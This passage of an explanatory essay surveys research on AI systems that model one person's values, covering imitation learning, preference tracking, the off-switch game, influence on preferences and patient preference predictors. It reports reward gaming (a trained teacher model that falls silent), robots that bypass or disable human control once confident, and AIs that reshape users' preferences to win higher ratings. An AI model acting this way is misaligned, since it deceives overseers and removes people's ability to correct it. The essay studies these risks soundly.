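The ordinary imitator gives both models equal weight and cancels the care one time in forty, even if model A is right and Maria would never cancel it. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities add up to 80%, so it asks Maria the other 20% of the time. As her answers rule out wrong models, the remaining models disagree less and it asks less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that its chance of asking tends towards zero, and that events which would be very unlikely if the person acted remain unlikely when the imitator acts.

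In their demonstration, an imitator gradually takes over from a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 simulated runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. But the imitator had a complete list of about half a million possible travel agents, including the real one. The proofs likewise assume that a correct model of the person is among the candidates. Nobody could write such a list for Maria, and the authors concede the assumption is often unrealistic.

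In later work, Cohen became more cautious about ordinary imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train an imitator further to earn rewards, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original. In a new situation, the original imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and the further training can make those actions much more likely if they earn rewards. Suppose the ordinary imitator in the table is trained further with rewards for saving money. Raising the chance of cancelling the care from 2.5% to 100% gives a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.025), or about 3.7. If the system then follows a simple pattern, such as refusing every expense, the original imitator soon gives that pattern a high probability, so continuing it adds very little to the divergence. According to the paper's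 theory, additional training data reduce this risk extremely slowly.

They tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get positive-sounding replies from the student, with a total KL allowance of 10 or 20 per conversation. With the larger allowance, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring system rated this silence as neutral. An allowance of 10 is enough to select behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the one trained with the larger allowance in 89% of comparisons.

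The experiment produced a bad teacher but no catastrophe, and the theory describes an idealised learner that nobody can build. The result is also consistent with the claim that pure imitation is safe, because the problem comes from the rewards. The result still matters because the leading language models get this kind of further training. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the system close to the cautious imitator instead. In the example, that imitator never cancels the care on its own, so the KL penalty for cancelling it would be infinite. They don't yet know how to build a practical version.

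### Fast copies, faster rivals and cruel originals

An emulation running 100 times faster than Maria would live through a century in a year. One commenter on Wyeth's essay said that his own values had changed in ten years, and that a faster copy of him would diverge sooner, if only because conversations with ordinary people would bore it. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since people judge their old values by their new ones. Wyeth is less optimistic in the essay, predicting that the emulation would have to keep studying its original just to understand her goals, and that near-perfect alignment would probably decay into caring somewhat. Developers could limit the drift by running each copy briefly and then restarting from Maria as she is now, but they would lose whatever the copy had learned.

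Wyeth also expects imitation to yield less capability for the same computing power than training a huge model and then rewarding it for results. If emulations were only, say, ten times as expensive, people might still run many of them because they trusted them more. But he guesses that the gap would widen, because human brains are not suited to improving themselves quickly. A commenter imagined a company that uses only emulated people competing with one that builds minds with a million items in working memory. Wyeth suggested that regulators could ban the second company's methods, that emulations might learn to improve themselves safely, or that the first company could start with enough of a lead. All of these are possible, but each needs either political success or research that doesn't yet exist. His plan is much stronger if governments pause the more dangerous kinds of AI, which would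 give fast emulations time to work on alignment.

A perfect copy of a cruel person would be cruel. The same commenter described a charming executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and feared that some believers, given the power, would build a real hell and condemn people to it. Wyeth would emulate many people, eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could restrain the rest as it does now. Another commenter was more worried about cruelty towards emulations, which their owners could abuse undetected on private servers. Wei Dai doubted that deep learning would soon cope with unfamiliar situations, and also feared what individuals might do with the resources of whole galaxies. Wyeth agreed that the first people to be emulated would need careful selection. Dai pointed out that selecting for philosophical ability would produce an unrepresentative group, with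 far more atheists than the general population, and that many people would oppose this.

Ordinary people also behave decently partly because they lack opportunities to do otherwise. Maria has never read her brother's private messages, but she has never had his password. An assistant that imitated her closely and could get into his accounts might read the messages, as she might if she had the password late at night after an argument.

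### What the plan assumes about values

Dai also asked why Wyeth thought that only an emulation could be aligned to a person. He suspected that Wyeth's reason was a contested view of what values are. Maria's wishes about her promise and her health are too vague to settle what to do about the room. If there are facts about how to turn such vague wishes into definite preferences, researchers could discover them and build them into an AI that was not an emulation of anyone. If there are no such facts, the only way to find out what Maria values may be to run an emulation of her mind and see what it settles on.

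Wyeth said that he basically held the second view. He thinks a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, so evaluating them exactly would mean running that mind. Dai objected to resting an alignment plan on an assumption that philosophers dispute and are unlikely to settle in time. Wyeth replied that the plan doesn't need the assumption, because if facts of this kind exist, some emulated people could discover them once the immediate danger from AI had passed.

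That reply supports emulation as a way to gain time, but not the claim that emulation is necessary. If there is a correct way to complete Maria's values, an AI that knew the correct way could serve her without being a copy of her. Dai added that a copy might then do worse, since a copy of someone who lacks the ability or inclination to work out her own values would lack it too.

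## Keeping the model current and deciding when to ask

A model of Maria that was accurate last year may be wrong today, whether it is a set of weights, a digital twin or a close imitation. Suppose she used to pay extra to keep the same carer but has begun to worry about her savings. She hasn't told the assistant, which sees only that she asks another agency for a cheaper quote in March.

### Preferences that change unannounced

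Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, treat an assistant's memory much as Liang and colleagues do, as an estimate of a hidden state that changes over time. Their state covers the user's health and routines as well as her wishes, and each message gives only partial and noisy evidence about it. A standard way to track such a state has two steps. The assistant first allows for the chance that the state *s* has changed to *s′* since it last looked:

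predicted(*s′*) = sum over *s* of P(*s′* | *s*) · belief(*s*)

It then updates this prediction on whatever it has just seen, using Bayes' rule.

Suppose that in February the assistant is 90% sure that Maria puts continuity before cost, and that each month there is a 5% chance that she switches from one priority to the other. Before the assistant learns anything new in March, the probability that she puts continuity first is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Suppose also that she would ask for a cheaper quote with probability 0.2 if she puts continuity first and 0.6 if she puts cost first. If she asks for one in March, the probability that she puts continuity first falls to 67%. A second request in April lowers it to 39%.

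Without the first step, the assistant would be slow to notice that her priorities had changed. After years of consistent behaviour, it might be 99.99% sure that she puts continuity first. If it assumed that her priorities never changed, it would take nine monthly requests for cheaper quotes to bring its confidence below 50%. If it allowed for a 5% chance of change each month, it would take three.

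The first step also shows how a model goes out of date without new data. If a value has a 5% chance of changing each month, the chance that it stays the same for a year is 0.95¹², or about 54%. (If the value can only switch between two states, the model would still be right 64% of the time, because some changes would have reversed.) If Maria has ten such values that change independently, the chance that all ten stay the same for a year is about 0.2%.

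It is uncertain how often people's preferences change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Participants had picked preferences they expected to be affected, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower, and some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency in how people rate. But an assistant could reasonably assume that preferences are more likely to change after a new job or a bereavement than in a quiet month.

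### How well assistants with memory keep up

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) tests whether chatbots can recognise the latest preference a user has expressed. Some newer tests are harder because the user never announces the change. In an example from Chao and colleagues, a user says she cycles to work, then mentions months later that she has broken her leg. If she then asks for a commuting plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest the bike, even though she never said she had stopped cycling.

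Their test has 400 scenarios of this kind, each with three questions. One checks directly whether the old fact still holds, another wrongly assumes that it does, and the third requests help that depends on the new situation. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often found the newer information but didn't act on it, and they tended to accept false assumptions in the user's question.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. A life event changed some of a user's preferences, and a later conversation mentioned the event but not the new preferences. The model then had to choose which of five replies best suited the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversation history,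 which probably explains some of the very low scores. This selection doesn't explain why all 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, or why their wrong answers favoured the outdated preference.

Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding the right conversation wasn't the main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Still, a model can't always infer a person's new preference from an event. If Maria's savings shrink, she might want a cheaper carer or fewer visits from the same one. A good assistant would ask her which she prefers, but asking earns no credit on a multiple-choice test.

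Results are better on some other tests. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on records of real users' activity, GPT-5.5 with a written memory scored 79.9% on tracking changed preferences, but its outdated rate was 25.7%. Systems also don't always act on the preferences they remember. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, then ignores it when recommending a Thai dish. The best systems in that study acted appropriately on no more than two thirds of the preferences they remembered.

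Part of the problem is how assistants search their memories. A common method retrieves the entries most similar to the current request, so a question about commuting brings up the user's bicycle but not their broken leg. *TransMem* (2026) instead stores each change as its own entry, recording what replaced what. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) traces one user's changing tastes in food through two kinds of memory. When the user gave up spicy food and pork, the system crossed them out in a summary it kept rewriting, but similarity search had no way to demote the old entries.

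*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two-step calculation. Its system stores beliefs about the user, each with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. The paper reports the best results of any memory system on two benchmarks. Recording where a preference applies matters because assistants also apply preferences in the wrong contexts. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found this problem when the assistant's memory was kept in files, whereas similarity search rarely supplied the right preference when the assistant needed it.

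### When to act and when to ask

An assistant that knows how unsure it is can use that to decide when to interrupt Maria. Let *p* be the chance that she would endorse an action, *L* the loss if she wouldn't, and *c* the cost of asking her. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c*, and she can then stop anything she doesn't want. The assistant should therefore act unasked only when

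(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*

If *L* is 100 and *c* is 5, *p* must exceed 0.95.

Combining this rule with the chance that a person changes their mind shows how long a confident model stays usable. In the table below, the assistant is 99% sure today that Maria approves of the action, and each month there is a 5% chance that she comes to reject it. Asking counts as a loss of 5. The losses are invented.

| Decision | Loss if she objects | *p* must exceed | How long the assistant can act without news |
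|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one late visit | 20 | 0.75 | Five months |
| Change care agency | 100 | 0.95 | Less than a month |
| Give up the care home room | 1,000 | 0.995 | It must ask now |

The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that Maria endorses about 95% of the actions to which the assistant gives a 95% chance. If she endorses only 85% of them, the expected loss at *L* = 100 is 15, three times the cost of the question the assistant didn't ask. Models that favour outdated preferences are likely to be overconfident in this way, because an old preference may have years of evidence behind it.

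The rule also assumes that she answers truthfully and knows enough to answer. Suppose one in ten of her answers is wrong, and a wrong answer leads to the same loss as a wrong action. The expected loss from asking is then 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, and the threshold for acting without her falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The less reliable her answers, the lower this threshold. That may be sensible when she is half asleep, but it also gives an assistant that underestimates her reliability a reason to stop consulting her.

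The burden of asking isn't fixed either. The tenth question of the day is more annoying than the first, and a question sent at eleven on Wednesday may get no reply by noon. But an answer today can also improve next month's decisions, so some questions are worth asking even when acting is better under the rule, which covers only one decision at a time.

### Why certainty removes the reason to defer

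The idea of deferring to people because one is unsure what they want has a mathematical form in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot doesn't know *U* and can do one of three things:

- act at once, for a payoff of *U*;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

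A human who always chooses correctly allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

Suppose the assistant could sign a contract with a new care agency, and signing would be worth either +10 or −10 to Maria. The table shows the expected payoff of signing at once and of letting her decide. In the last column, she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

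| Chance that the contract is good for her | Sign at once | Let Maria decide | Let a fallible Maria decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If Maria never makes mistakes, the assistant gains 4 by waiting for her when it is 60% sure, 0.1 when it is 99% sure, and nothing when it is 100% sure. If she does make mistakes, an assistant that is certain has a reason to bypass her. With a 5% error rate, waiting is better only while the assistant is less than 95% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, which is more common when little is at stake, and get the same pattern. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

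Sometimes the robot should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let her switch it off. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it with no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. Their game has no penalty for asking, which the rule in the previous section adds.

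This matters for person models because their purpose is to reduce uncertainty about one person. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from that source, then decide for itself. A digital twin of Maria would be such a source. One protection is to assume that her values change. If each has a 5% chance of changing each month, an assistant that has heard nothing for a month can't be more than 95% sure of any of them. Another protection is that she may know something the assistant doesn't, for instance that the new agency once lost her neighbour's keys, so her opinion would still be useful even if the assistant knew her values perfectly.

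### When the assistant changes the person

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's actions don't affect how fast Maria changes. But if the assistant takes over more and more of her father's care and sends her a cheerful report each evening, she may start visiting him less and stop wanting to visit more often. A correctly updated model would then show that she is very satisfied, even though the assistant helped change what she wants.

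Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Besides the state of the world *s*, their version has a cognitive state *θ*, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action *a* can affect both:

T(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R_θ*, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently. If no policy is best according to every version the person could become, someone has to decide which versions count.

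In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one.

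Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences an AI should satisfy. All of them fail somewhere.

| Whose judgement counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob. |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI can convert Bob even if it plans only one step ahead. |
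| The person's at the start | It can lock in views the person would have outgrown, and it pushes Derek into a life he hates. |
| That of the selves the person would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry. |
| The person's at each moment, with the AI forbidden to alter how they change | In most of the examples, the AI may do nothing at all. |
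| The person's now, with no thought for the future | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases at once and destroys trust later. It is also less capable. |
| That of one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and satisfying it can still turn the person into someone else. |
| Every possible version's, each of which must be at least as well off as without the AI | If the versions disagree enough, the AI may again do nothing. |

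Some of these answers resemble current practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time follow the first. Standard training on human comparisons is close to the sixth. It is also close to the second, since raters judge a reply after reading it. Fitting a reward model once and optimising it for a long time, as a developer might with a model of Maria, comes close to the third. Refitting the model regularly may not help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would sincerely report wanting more conspiracies.

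The mathematics doesn't show that Bob's conversion is illegitimate or that his later ratings shouldn't count, though most people would say both. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Maria might dread a carers' support group, go because the assistant nags her, and end up glad that she went. Distinguishing her case from Bob's requires judging how each of them changed, as well as how satisfied they were afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in the person's own values, which their formalism doesn't yet do directly.

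Their deliberately simple examples prove that failures can happen, not that they are common. They also assume that the AI knows every version of the person and how each action would change her, and that doing nothing is a meaningful policy. That policy is hard to define for an assistant that has run Maria's affairs for two years, because stopping would change her life too. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Some AI systems also influence people through flattery or deliberate manipulation, but even an honest assistant would have to choose among the eight answers.

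### Advisers that hold people to their values or follow them

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personal moral adviser, a language model trained on one person's writings, conversations and behaviour, that would leave decisions to the user. The paper objects that earlier designs work from a fixed set of values, while people's values change with experience and partly come from the choices they make. The proposed adviser would track these changes and explain how it reached its conclusions and how confident it was, so that the user could accept or reject its account of her.

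In their example, Alex cares deeply about her family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. The adviser notices that she is visiting home less often and suggests video calls. It also tells her that her values have shifted over the past year from family and loyalty towards career and success. Both messages rest on much the same evidence. Fewer visits could mean that she is failing to live by her values or that her values have changed, and the right advice depends on which is true.

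In Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, this becomes the "Anchoring Problem". An adviser can drop anchor, holding the user to the values she started with, or chase the horizon, adopting whatever she now says she values. The first ignores real changes of mind. The second accepts every excuse. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals, and she replies that they aren't hers. There are three possible explanations:

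1. The model was wrong about her.
2. She has really changed her mind.
3. She still holds the ideal but is disowning it because it is hard to live up to, or because she doesn't know herself well.

If she is honest and knows herself, her wording helps to separate the first two. "I never believed that" suggests a bad model, while "I no longer believe that" suggests a change. The third is hard to identify because it can sound like either of the others.

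Lang proposes that the adviser work it out with her in conversation. By default, the adviser supports the values she has endorsed after deliberation. If she disowns one, it asks what has changed and how she feels about the change. It expects a fuller explanation for a sudden, large change than for a small one. If the answer remains unclear, it leaves its models as they are until it learns more.

Suppose Maria tells such an adviser on Tuesday night that her promise to her father no longer binds her. If she feels that she is betraying herself, that is evidence that she is exhausted and making excuses. If the promise seems to belong to someone she used to be, that suggests her values have really changed. Lang accepts that these signs can mislead and gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping a slave escape because he believes that helping is wrong. An adviser that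 took his guilt as a sign of weakness would have sided with the worse of his two values.

One objection is that asking Maria to justify herself could change her mind. People often give machines more authority than they deserve, and she might accept the adviser's account of her and then change to match it. Giubilini and colleagues raise the same worry about self-fulfilling prophecies. Lang replies that advertisers, friends and family already influence people's values, and that an adviser could default to the least intrusive style. That is a fair answer for someone who consults the adviser occasionally, but a weaker one for someone who is isolated and asks it about everything.

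Nobody has tested either proposal, and Giubilini and colleagues describe theirs as purely theoretical. Judging by the memory tests, present systems would struggle, since a model that misses what a broken leg means for cycling is unlikely to tell exhaustion from a change of heart. Lang's adviser can only decline to revise its models until the user explains herself, so it cannot overrule anyone. But if Maria's assistant followed the same policy while also acting for her, it would keep turning down the room because of a promise she says she has given up.

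## Models that stand in for patients, voters and users

An unconscious patient can't argue with an assistant the way Maria can, but somebody still has to choose the treatment. Medicine has more experience than any other field with working out what someone who can't be asked would choose, and medical researchers have made detailed proposals for having a model do part of this work.

Under the usual rule, *substituted judgment*, whoever decides for the patient, normally a close relative, should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a moral claim, that doctors ought to act on the answer. A person model can help only with the factual question. The main alternative is to choose whatever best serves the patient's well-being, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based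 Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) discusses both rules.

### How well relatives predict

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a relative guessed her wishes correctly, so researchers test patients who can still answer. The patient says what she would want in an imagined emergency, and the relative separately predicts her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, restate the results of their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. Relatives were right about 68% of the time. Relatives chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and doctors did worse than relatives.

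According to the review, talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either, but other evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were much more accurate, and a 1997 study in which relatives improved after hearing the patient talk about her values. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such conversations only made relatives less likely to answer that they didn't know.

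An accuracy of 68% can overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes, because some yes-or-no questions are easy to get right without knowing the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-relative pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Relatives were right in 192 cases, but always answering yes would have been right in 195, because that many patients wanted the drug. The study also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for a question about joining a clinical trial.

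Relatives may mistake their own wishes for the patient's. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which relatives' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to influence their recommendations. Patients' preferences can also change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

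### Predicting from other patients, and from the patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues tried replacing the relative with a rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule is based on surveys of Americans in general and includes nothing about the individual. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation.

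In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a full proposal, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a large survey that would record people's age, religion, education, experiences and attitudes, and what they would want in various medical situations. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's details and get the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. If 90% of men like Maria's father would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke, she might want to know that before answering for him.

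Critics replied that this is the wrong kind of evidence. On the strictest version of the objection, a decision made for someone should rest only on reasons the person considered or would have considered. Maria's father, for example, might well refuse the ventilator, but his reason would not be that he is a man of eighty-three.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing to fine-tune a language model on material the patient had agreed to share, such as emails, health records, answers to questionnaires and choices in specially designed experiments. They could give medical material more weight by showing it to the model more times during training. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want the decision made (for example, how much say the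 family should have), and how strongly the patient felt about each. Their opening case is a woman of 26 in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Her own writing might suggest that she would accept further tube feeding, even if most women like her would refuse it.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Starke and colleagues (2025), a group that included two critics of the design, built the closest thing to a working version. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, they used survey data on 1,811 Swiss participants to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on the kind of data a hospital would hold, and one on more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy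 was 70.6%.

This is a real result, but it is weaker evidence for using personal data than it might seem, because even the demographic model was more accurate than the partners. The accuracy also means little without the share of participants who wanted resuscitation. If two thirds did, a model that always answered yes would score 67%.

Language models have reached about the same level. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of choices between treatments. When given only five of a patient's earlier answers, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Ten answers raised this to 64%, after which performance levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently an account of the same project, describes the 50 patients as synthetic, built from real choices about cancer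 care that traded survival against health and cost. In a follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the accuracy of about 70% came from data in which people's preferences were much alike. GPT-4 may have learned what the typical patient wants, and they consider it unclear whether it could predict the choices of patients who differ.

None of these systems is a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own writing. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. As evidence that one could work, they cite the 85% figure for Park and colleagues' interview-based twins. That figure is a ratio, not the share of answers the twins got right, and most of the questions were not medical.

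Experts told Ars Technica in October 2025 that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes plans by the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad to test models on patient data from Seattle's Harborview hospital. The eventual aim is for the models to be right about two thirds of the time, as relatives already are. Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was correct. Earp and colleagues add that a survivor's answer may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill.

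Developers also have to decide what the model should learn to predict. A team that planned a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that this quickly became tricky, because the model could predict either the instruction in the patient's file or the instruction the patient would have wanted there. Files are easy to obtain, but a model trained on them could repeat errors made when doctors didn't ask patients what they wanted.

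### A correct prediction is not consent

Consent is something a person does that changes what others are allowed to do, and even a perfect prediction is only evidence that the person would have consented. If Maria's neighbour correctly predicts that she would lend him her car and borrows it while she is out, he has still taken it without permission.

One reply is that a relative's guess isn't consent either. When a patient can't consent, doctors must rely on some substitute, and it seems odd to reject the more accurate one for a defect they share. Earp and colleagues defend their design largely by making this comparison with current practice. They also point out that some patients have no relatives to guess for them.

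The reply works against anyone who treats a daughter's prediction as her father's own decision. But he may have appointed her, which was his own decision, and he may have cared more about who decided than about what they decided. A patient could appoint a model in the same way, and Shalowitz and colleagues suggested asking people, while they can still answer, whether they would prefer a relative or a predictor. Earp and colleagues welcome another suggestion, that the model draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. Doctors would then be following the patient's own decision, at least in the situations the directive covers.

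Critics also object that a model doesn't grasp the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues doubt that it needs to. If a grandfather wants no treatment when his chance of recovery falls below 25%, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. The model could also cite evidence, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to speak to his family. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that prediction isn't needed if such an email exists, because a tool that finds it and shows it to the family is enough, and that without such evidence the model has little to base a prediction on. This seems right about the email but is less convincing where a patient left hundreds of faint clues that no relative could combine, although nobody has shown that a language model can combine them either.

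In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else supported the idea of a model that predicts what the patient would want. They wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care. The other five wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* argues that a predictor's output probably wouldn't remain just advice. Courts have given priority to what the patient would have wanted, so a clinical team might feel bound by a number presented as the patient's preference.

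Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, let 15 people try training an agent to act as their proxy for care decisions. They concluded that designers would need to manage users' expectations and decide who oversees the agent and when it must stop. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that equal error rates across groups are not enough for fairness, because the model should also faithfully represent each patient's worldview. A devout patient could reasonably object to a model that used their postcode and age in place of their faith, even if it predicted their choice correctly.

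The medical argument for predicting a patient's choice depends on the patient being unable to answer. Maria can answer on Tuesday night, so that argument doesn't apply to her assistant. If she falls asleep and the deadline passes at noon, her position is a little more like the patient's. Even then, the assistant could have asked her in advance what to do when it can't reach her.

### Letting models vote

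Groups have another reason to use models, since their members won't vote on every case. In *virtual democracy*, each participant judges a sample of cases, a system learns a model of each person from those judgements, and the models vote on each new case.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues modelled voters using about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. To keep the system fast, they averaged the parameters of everyone's models into a single model. According to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), this is a common shortcut, and the averaged model's prediction then stands in for the result of a vote. Like a pooled preference model, the averaged model may describe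 nobody.

Keeping the models separate doesn't protect minorities by itself. If 60 voters always want one thing and 40 always want another, the 40 lose every majority vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* therefore studies rules that share influence among voters over a series of decisions. One of its tests used the Moral Machine data, with a model of each country as a voter and 100 rounds of 100 alternatives each. The paper warns that the results don't show such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

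*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using survey answers to make ethical decisions. One of the website's creators had said its purpose was to find out what people prefer, yet the voting system used their answers to decide what a car should do. If there is no agreed standard of right and wrong, no test can show that the system decides ethically. Defenders can answer that a fair procedure may be the best option available when people disagree. That answer is stronger when the people affected are the ones whose models vote, but most pedestrians have no model in the vote.

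In Pittsburgh, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed WeBuildAI with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that collects surplus food. For each donation, a dispatcher has to choose among hundreds of organisations that could use it. They published the project in 2019.

1. Donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in distance, local poverty, size and how recently they had received food.
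2. The system learned a model from each participant's comparisons. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose whichever of the two represented them better.
3. When a donation came in, every model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings by Borda count, giving some groups more weight than others. The participants had a say in the weights.
4. The dispatcher saw the recipients at the top of the combined list and made the final choice.

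When tested on records of past donations, the system distributed food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without longer drives. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and comparing the models' choices with past practice revealed inconsistencies in how staff had allocated food. The participants' confidence doesn't show that the models were accurate but, unlike an unconscious patient, each participant could inspect her model and reject it.

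### Accurate models, different winners

Suppose a van full of bread could go to a nearby shelter, a food pantry in a poor suburb, or a school that hasn't had a delivery for a month. Three people vote through their models, and each model scores the options from 0 to 10 exactly as its person would. The numbers are invented.

| | Shelter | Pantry | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Driver | 7 | 6 | 5 |
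| Charity worker | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| First choices | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 5 | **6** | 4.7 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | **4** |

The shelter wins if the option with the most first choices is chosen, and it would also beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. The pantry has the highest average score because the charity worker cares so much about it. The school wins under a rule that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. Better models of the three people couldn't settle which rule to use, since these models are already perfect.

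The average also depends on how people use the scale. If the charity worker were more reserved and halved her scores to 0.5, 5 and 2, the shelter would have the highest average, even though her ranking, and perhaps the strength of her feelings, would be the same. Rules that use only rankings avoid this problem, but they can't account for how much people care.

WeBuildAI's designers chose Borda count because Anson Kahng and colleagues had shown in 2019 that it is robust to random errors in the models. That is a good technical argument, but someone who thinks the least satisfied person should come first has no reason to accept it.

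### Choosing the jury, writing the options, simulating the debate

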